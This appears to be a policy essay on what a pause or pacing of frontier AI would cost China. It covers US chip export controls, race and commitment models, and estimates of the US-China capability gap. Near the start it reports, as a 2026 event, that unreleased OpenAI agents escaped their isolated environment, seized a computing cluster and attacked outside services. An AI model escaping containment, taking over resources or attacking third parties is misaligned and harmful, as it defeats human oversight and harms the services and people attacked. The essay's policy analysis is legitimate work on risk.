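# What a pause on frontier AI would cost China

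## What a pause would restrict and what export controls already restrict

A pause on frontier AI would be an agreement among governments to temporarily stop training AI models more capable than those that already exist. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them, with the American companies ahead, so a pause without either country would leave a major developer free to continue. China would enter a pause with its access to advanced AI chips already restricted by US export controls, which began in October 2022 and remain in force in December 2026. Export controls limit how many of these chips Chinese developers can get, while a pause would limit what developers may do with the chips they have. Any estimate of what China would lose from a pause has to separate these two effects.

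Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text, code and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly correcting those numbers until the network predicts the data well. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, often for months.

Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A single answer takes very little computing, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes a great deal. So does running agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves.

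Compute is the chip capacity available for training models or running them, which is called inference. Largely the same hardware does both, including Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the recent trade dispute. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide it between building its next model and serving its current one. The distinction has become less clear inside the labs, because developers now use finished models as programmers and research assistants on the next model. This is technically inference, but it speeds up the development of new models, and much of the 2026 debate is about it.

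### How the question became practical in 2026

Proposals to pause AI date back at least to a 2023 open letter. An incident in July 2026 gave them practical weight. Unreleased OpenAI models, working together as agents, broke out of the isolated environment where the company was running them, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

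Employees of the leading labs then petitioned the US government. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, counted more than 1,100 signatures about a week after news of the break-in, and IFP puts the July total above 1,300. The signers asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should at least have the option of slowing it. IFP found good evidence for the trend towards automation, but much less for how far it would speed up progress or how dangerous the result would be. It still thought the risks were serious enough to justify preparing.

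Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human work, which he said had been accelerating progress since roughly that summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet.

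His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices from within. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and compliance can be verified.

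China enters at the third step, which has the most conditions. Amodei also said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped it might allow an extra year or two to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. It proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. But it rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He runs a company that builds frontier models, so he has a commercial interest in opposing a halt, but that interest also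 makes his support for any slowdown more significant.

Others want the halt that he rules out. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if that failed and Beijing seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. This disagreement over how long a delay must last determines how much China's cooperation matters. The United States might be able to delay for a few months without Beijing and keep its lead, but by Lifland's reckoning a delay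 of many years without Beijing would hand the lead to China.

### What each kind of limit forbids

People use "pause" and "slowdown" for several different rules. The main ones under discussion are these.

| Limit | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Training any model more capable than an agreed ceiling | Running, selling and adapting existing models; training below the ceiling |
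| Compute cap | Using more than a set amount of compute for one training run, or for AI research as a whole | Any research that fits under the cap; a cap on research alone also leaves inference for customers free |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Letting AI models build more capable successors beyond a defined degree of automation | Training that people direct, and all other uses of AI |
| Pacing by waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones until a set time has passed | Training that model, putting it to other uses, and continuing research with older models |

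A capability ceiling is awkward to apply because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until its training is well advanced. Amodei would let government block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that government should have this power but expects every use of it to involve contested judgement calls, because risk assessment is in a poor state. He has more hope for caps on the compute that companies devote to AI research. Inspectors can, at least in principle, count chips before anyone has established what a model can do. But a fixed cap restricts capability less each year, because researchers keep learning to get more from the same chips.

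A ban on recursive self-improvement would have to define it. Amodei describes a range of activities, from using models to speed up calculations on chips and write code that filters training data, which AI companies have done for years, to a model building its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor doing the same. He considers the latter, "full" recursive self-improvement, dangerous for any company to attempt. The law would have to draw a line somewhere in between, and he proposes doing so with a waiting period. Developers would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

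*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland modelled a 60-to-90-day wait and found a median delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research, and of three and a half to five months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates derive from the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Both are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

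Anthropic's own first steps are smaller still. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Lifland's modelling suggests this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks that figure is slightly too low.

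IFP proposes a version of pacing that deals more directly with how chips are used. Government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to safety work, inference or new applications. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today. The proposal is very different from a halt to training, and a government could accept one while refusing the other.

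### US export controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued two rules on 7 October 2022 to keep China from acquiring semiconductor and supercomputer items that could help modernise its military. Exporters needed a licence for chips above set performance thresholds, and BIS would refuse applications by default. On 17 October 2023, according to an account on the legal news site Mondaq, BIS extended the controls to less capable chips, more types of chipmaking equipment and more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, need a licence before sending chips to certain blacklisted firms, even when the chips are made outside the United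 States, if American technology was used to make them.

Since November 2023, the licence requirement for advanced chips has also applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever its data center is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026 because its decision not to enforce a later rule had left some companies unsure.

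In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that an AI processor needs close beside it, and to more chipmaking tools. The memory and tool controls matter because they limit China's ability to make its own chips, in addition to the existing limits on importing finished ones.

The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries, and controlled the export of some model weights (a model's trained parameters). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that BIS would not enforce it.

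US policy on Nvidia's sales to China has swung sharply. In April 2025 Washington began to require licences for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the thresholds, and that summer it let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) records. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and lesser chips, but kept the presumption for more powerful ones. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that only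 chips already on sale in the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia cannot use this route for a chip designed specially for China.

Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume that goes to American users, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips must pass through the United States for laboratory tests on their way to China. The US government collects its payment through a 25 per cent tariff on that import.

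Part of China's present chip shortage is Beijing's own choice, made to build up domestic suppliers. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the stop was permanent.

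Cloud access was the large remaining gap in the export controls. A Chinese company that could not import chips could rent them in a data center in Malaysia, for example. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the center will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same requirement applies when a data center that already has the chips starts to serve such customers.

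"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Linked data centers count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Providers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS left high-bandwidth memory out of this control and exempted the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies. It reviews licence applications case by case rather than refusing them all.

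The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. It narrows the ways foundries can clear certain chip designers' orders, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, is also on hold. BIS suspended it that November for a year, and in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Export controls have changed abruptly and unevenly, but Morrison Foerster's lawyers judge that the long-term direction is clearly towards limiting the compute with which Chinese companies can develop and deploy frontier models.

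### Why a training limit and a chip limit bear differently on China

Export controls and a training halt affect development and deployment differently. Export controls reduce the supply of chips. Chinese developers may still train whatever their chips allow, but they have fewer chips for both training and inference. A training halt would restrict how developers use their chips, forbidding the training it covers but leaving every chip available for other work.

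Suppose, hypothetically, that American developers have 100 units of compute and Chinese developers have 10, and that each side uses half to build more capable models. A training halt would let the Americans move up to 50 units to inference and the Chinese up to 5, so the ten-to-one ratio in running models would stay the same. If a pause instead capped each side's research compute at 20 units, the Americans would have to cut theirs by 60 per cent, while the Chinese could carry on as before until they had enough chips to reach the cap. For a country short of chips, such a cap would mainly restrict planned growth.

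The effect of a waiting period on China could depend on how the rule defines "frontier". Anthropic's version covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If the frontier means the best model anywhere, a Chinese lab that trails it would rarely have to wait. If it means each company's own best model, the Chinese lab would wait as often as an American one.

None of these limits would relieve the chip shortage by itself, and their American supporters generally do not intend them to. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while maintaining export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for that purpose. IFP recommends stronger controls on chips and chipmaking tools to extend the American lead and so gain time and leverage. If export controls stayed in place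 during a training halt, they would mainly restrict inference, the use of AI in Chinese offices, factories and public services. Washington can tighten or loosen these controls unilaterally, but it would need Beijing's consent for an agreed limit on Chinese training.

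## How to count the cost of a pause to a country that is behind

The cost of a pause to China is how much worse its prospects would be at a given future date with the pause than without it. Comparing a pause with the situation today would give a different answer, because the positions of China and the United States would keep changing without an agreement. If China is seven months behind now, a two-year pause that kept it seven months behind would help it if the gap would otherwise have grown to fourteen months, but would hold it back if it would otherwise have caught up.

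A government's hopes are also a poor baseline. In 1993 China and India signed an agreement that reaffirmed a status quo on their disputed border that China had largely imposed. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, counts this as a relative loss for India, because India got less than it wanted. But India might have got no more without the agreement, in which case it lost nothing by signing. Likewise, a pause would deprive China of the lead in AI only to the extent that China would otherwise have won it.

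### The five terms

Five terms make up the difference:

Net cost = lost relative position + forgone benefits + lost capital value − reduced harm from catastrophe + expected loss from cheating

Relative position is China's strength in AI compared with that of the United States. If the pause leaves China closer to the frontier than it would otherwise have been, this term is negative, meaning that China gains. Forgone benefits are what better models would have done for China's economy, science and public services, regardless of what models the United States had.

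A formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why these two terms need separate entries. The paper models two competing firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls, more slowly, as its rival's capability grows. With the values used in the paper's examples, an advance of one unit by both firms multiplies each firm's profit by about 2.7. A pause that prevented this advance would leave the gap between the firms unchanged but still cost both of them a great deal of profit.

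The capital term covers chips and data centers that companies bought to train ever larger models. The same chips can run existing models, so the term should include only the value that owners cannot recover by switching to inference. It can also double count losses, because a data center is worth what its future services are worth. An estimate that includes all the services lost to a pause already includes most of the data center's lost value.

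How much a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe depends on where the danger comes from. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that models too capable for current safety methods remain dangerous until safety research catches up, even during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that the danger comes only from developing new technology, so stopping removes all future risk while firms keep earning from what they have built. A training halt, which leaves existing models in use, would therefore make China safer at once if the danger comes only from development, but if existing models remain dangerous, it would do so only as safety research caught up. Either way, part of the benefit would come from limits on American models, which China cannot get by pausing alone.

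The last term is the probability that the other side cheats, multiplied by the extra harm if it does. Without a pause, American developers would be advancing openly, so the extra harm comes from China having held back while they cheated.

These terms have no common unit, so a government has to decide how much relative position it would give up for a given reduction in risk. The theories relevant to a pause differ mainly over that decision.

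### Relative and absolute gains

A state makes an absolute gain from an agreement if it ends up better off than it would have been without it, and a relative gain if it gains more than its rival. Liberal institutionalists, a school of international relations theory, assume that states focus mainly on absolute gains, and they are fairly optimistic about cooperation. Realists hold that cooperation often fails because states fear that a rival will gain more. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that liberals had misunderstood how the absence of any authority above states discourages cooperation.

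If China cared only about absolute gains, it would accept any pause whose added safety was worth more to it than the benefits and capital it lost, even if the pause locked in the American lead. If it cared only about relative gains, it would reject a pause that locked in that lead whenever it expected to catch up without one. It would also accept a pause that made both countries poorer, as long as the United States lost more.

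Duncan Snidal found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replies that Snidal's assumptions sidestep the realist argument. Snidal offers a further proof that his result does not depend on those assumptions. Even if Snidal is right, his result is little help here, because two countries build nearly all frontier models.

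Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, not to a fixed preference. On this view, a state worries much more about a rival's gains when the rival could use them against it. This seems the most useful version for estimating China's costs. The weight given to relative position would depend on whether Beijing expects an American lead to produce military power or mainly better commercial software, and it could change during negotiations.

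### What race models predict for a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner builds the AI safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between them.

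Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The follower can overtake only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. If the leader's safety is *s* and the gap is *D*, winning this way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to make the cut as long as *s* is at most *D*/*e*. The leader keeps full safety if the gap is large enough, or otherwise lowers its safety to *D*/*e*, and wins in both cases.

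In this model the follower never wins, but the closer it is, the more risk the leader takes. With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and the follower's expected payoff is 0.1. An enforceable agreement on full safety would raise that payoff to 0.5, even though the leader would still win. With a gap of 0.4, the agreement would raise it only from 0.4 to 0.5, because the leader is already fairly careful. If enmity is 1, so that defeat is as bad as disaster, the agreement is worth nothing to the follower.

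Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this with a later model, in which rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners to win. If inspections under a pause revealed how far behind China was, they could have either effect, depending on the size of the gap.

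In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose either to pause, with full safety, or to race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that side wins. The question is how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before each side prefers to pause.

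In a winner-takes-all race where the states are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, and the rival is pausing too, the model's threshold is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win when the two are level. It rises to about 4.2 for a laggard that is very far behind, and falls for the frontrunner as its lead grows. A distant laggard is harder to restrain because racing multiplies its small chance of winning but adds little to the risk of catastrophe, since in this model a state that races causes a catastrophe only if it wins. If the rival is racing, the laggard's threshold is about 8.9 when the two are level and up to 18.7 when it is behind.

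This suggests that a large gap makes a pause less attractive to China. But the model assumes that a mutual pause leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. If China could catch up during the pause, its threshold for accepting one would be lower.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that if both players share the catastrophe and lose a lot by coming second, they race however large the catastrophe would be. The disagreement is partly about how much a state reduces its own danger by holding back. If its rival will race anyway, a state that holds back still faces the risk its rival creates and probably comes second as well. An agreement binding both sides would change this calculation if each believed the other was complying.

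*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes one outcome that is much better for the follower, which Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or wait, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows. When risk is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, so they race. When risk is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. When risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are possible, and the leader has reason to wait only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one example with intermediate risk, a leader earns 0.340 if it slows down and its rival never does, compared with 0.345 if it races at once. Unless the risk was high, China's gain from such an arrangement would therefore depend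 on American confidence that China would slow down once it had caught up.

### The commitment problem

That difficulty is an example of a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One reason is that no one can make them keep to the division later. A state that is weak now but growing stronger may promise to be generous, but its rival may expect it to break the promise once it is strong enough.

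Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the benefit of staying at peace. In his simplest case, with patient states, the stronger state attacks now if *x*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *x* is the coming rise in its rival's chance of victory and *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the stronger state attacks when that rise is more than 25 percentage points.

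Powell writes about war, and refusing a pause is much less drastic, but his condition still roughly applies. The less a government thinks it would lose without an agreement, the smaller the shift in power needed to prevent one. If it thinks it would lose only 5 per cent of what is at stake by racing, a shift of little more than 5 points would be enough. A government that considers racing very dangerous could tolerate a much larger shift.

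The problem is worse when what states bargain over is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Frontier AI would be another case if it added to military strength. Powell reports a result by the political scientist James Fearon that states can still avoid war as long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly, because the weaker side is never quite better off fighting. Powell adds that a sudden jump in power can make the bargain fail. A pause is therefore riskier for China if its end, or a secret violation, could suddenly give the United States a large advantage.

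### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, China is 7 months behind the leader and a training halt lasts 24 months. Without the halt, the gap would change by *w* months every month. During the halt, China closes a share *k* of the remaining gap each year, for example by training up to the agreed ceiling. The gap is measured in months of progress at the pace before the halt, since the leader reaches no new levels during it.

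After two years the gap is 7 + 24*w* without the halt and 7(1 − *k*)² with it.

| Monthly change without a halt (*w*) | Gap after 24 months without a halt | Gap after a pure freeze (*k* = 0) | Gap after a halt with *k* = 20% | Yearly catch-up China needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 14.2 | 7 | 4.5 | None |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | None |
| −0.1 | 4.6 | 7 | 4.5 | About 19% |
| −0.2 | 2.2 | 7 | 4.5 | About 44% |

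Whether a pause helps or hurts China's relative position depends on how the gap would change without it and on how much China can catch up during it. Suppose China is 7 months behind today and the pause lasts two years. If China would otherwise fall behind by another 0.3 months every month, a pause that only freezes the gap leaves the gap about half as large as it would have been. If China would otherwise catch up by 0.2 months every month, the same freeze leaves China almost five months further behind than it would have been. In that case, China gains from a pause only if it can close more than about 44 per cent of the gap each year while the pause lasts.

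Pacing would affect the gap in the same direction as a pause, but by less. If it halved the speed of both countries, the gap would change as much in two years as it otherwise would in one. After two years, it would be 10.6 months instead of 14.2 in the first case, and 4.6 months instead of 2.2 in the last.

Cheating can reverse the result. If the United States secretly continued at full speed for the whole 24 months while China complied, the gap would grow from 7 months to 31. If the probability of such cheating is *p*, the expected gap after a freeze is 7 + 24*p* months. When *w* is +0.3, the freeze therefore improves China's expected position only if *p* is below 30 per cent, and when *w* is zero, any chance of cheating makes it worse. Early detection limits the damage. If China discovered the violation after six months, it would be 13 months behind and could resume training. *Racing to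 Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, and finds that a long enough delay can make endless racing self-sustaining.

Relative position is zero-sum, so a halt that improves China's position worsens that of the United States. Both could still accept a halt if each expected its relative position to worsen without one. If each expected its position to improve without a halt, the case for one would have to rest on safety.

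### Where the example could mislead

A gap in months may be a poor measure of power. Seven months is a bigger difference when models are improving quickly. A gap in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run, which export controls directly affect. The value of a lead also depends on how predictable the race is. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88 per cent chance of winning when there is little uncertainty about the technology and 73 per cent when there is more. If some level of capability gave the first country to reach it a decisive advantage, being two months behind could be nearly as bad as being fourteen months behind.

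A pause would also affect groups within China differently. A company that trains frontier models would bear much of the loss, in both forgone benefits and capital, while a factory that only uses existing models might gain if more chips became available for inference. Powell describes a domestic version of the commitment problem, in which a country fights a war it would have avoided as a unitary actor because its factions cannot trust one another to share the benefits of peace. A pause that was good for China as a whole could fail in the same way if the groups that stood to lose did not believe they would be compensated. Pressure for short-term results can also distort the decision. Roussel and colleagues give the American four-year election cycle as an example, but leave such internal contests out of their model.

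Finally, leaders may disagree about the catastrophe term, both on how likely a catastrophe is and on how much weight to give harm that may be years away. The 15 per cent estimate used by Roussel and colleagues draws on surveys of AI researchers, and a government need not share it. If the figure is 1 per cent, the threshold for preferring a mutual pause rises from about 1.6 to 3.8 times the value of a safe win for a laggard that is level with its rival, and from about 4.2 to 8.5 times for one that is far behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that more patient players can sustain pacing at least as easily as less patient ones, and often more easily, because they give more weight to the greater dangers that come later in a race. Two leaderships could therefore agree on the capability gap, its trend and the chance of cheating, and still disagree about whether a pause was worthwhile.

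## How far Chinese AI is behind and whether the gap is growing

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones, while user rankings show them nearly level. How much China would lose from a pause depends on the size of this gap and how it is changing.

### Four ways to measure the gap

User-preference rankings show the smallest gap. On sites such as Arena, people give two anonymous models the same request and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, uses this kind of comparison. Hajdari reports that it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, in March 2026. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model in about 56 per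 cent of comparisons. Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford report's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed".

The percentage is less informative than it looks because these ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to about 1.6 per cent without changing how often either model wins. Hajdari also gives a gap of more than 1,300 points for May 2023, but that is a doubtful starting point for a trend, because a lead that large would mean the American model won practically every vote. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record.

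Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 145.1 on its release in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the lag was nearly seven months. But the error range for Kimi's score is 142.8 to 147.0. If the true score were 147.0, the nearest American match would be xAI's Grok 4, from July, and the lag would be only four months.

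According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Most of these open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is a reasonable proxy for China's lag, though imperfect because Chinese companies also keep some models closed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, according to a copy of its text titled *Caisi states open models lag behind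 the American frontier*. It combines the results using a technique adapted from exam design, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together.

A fourth measure is how well models perform long agentic tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, favours rating tasks by how long they take a person, because working time has an economic meaning that a benchmark percentage lacks. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a test of this sort on Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. The model had to complete 32 steps in order in a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished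 the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and the test covers only cybersecurity, so it does not measure agentic work in general.

### Why the measures disagree

The gap looks smallest on tasks that several models already do well. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 took first place in an Arena ranking for building web pages, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39 per cent and was far behind. When most answers are good, users choose largely on taste, and a test that the best models nearly complete (a saturated test) cannot measure further progress. The UK and US testers saw the same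 pattern within a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which divides the exploitation of software flaws into stages. K3 made some progress overall but did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable American models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. The blogger gleech, who examined how reliable such scores are, suspects that Chinese models do worse than American ones on tasks they have not seen before. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 fit that suspicion, since two of the largest gaps were on CAISI's own private tests. A commenter under *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* read the results this way but also noted, less charitably, that a US agency had found American models best on tests that only it could run. One of CAISI's held-out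 tests, the semi-private part of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, comes from outside the agency and so offers a partial check.

Benchmark scores also depend on how much computing a model uses for each answer. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of K3's benchmark scores came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more text per task than comparable tests of Fable or Sol. He expected K3 to be weaker in practical use than its scores suggested. He estimated that it trailed by at least four months and most likely six, with a larger gap in pretraining and a smaller one in the later stages of training.

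Comparisons of released models leave out whatever the labs hold back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI has an internal model beyond its GPT-6.2 generation. A Chinese model can therefore match the best publicly available American model while an American lab is already using a better one internally. Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well, but if American labs hold back more, public comparisons understate the gap.

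### The Chinese models of summer 2026

Until June, the case for near-parity depended mainly on user rankings. Then Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spinoff also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) called it the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that it ranked second on a coding leaderboard but fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

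Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June, and cost 40 per cent less. In the Artificial Analysis rankings cited in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the newest American models. It was close to the public frontier on many tests but well short of it in mathematics and cyberattack. The Chamber's article also reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, which is a stronger claim than the rankings support.

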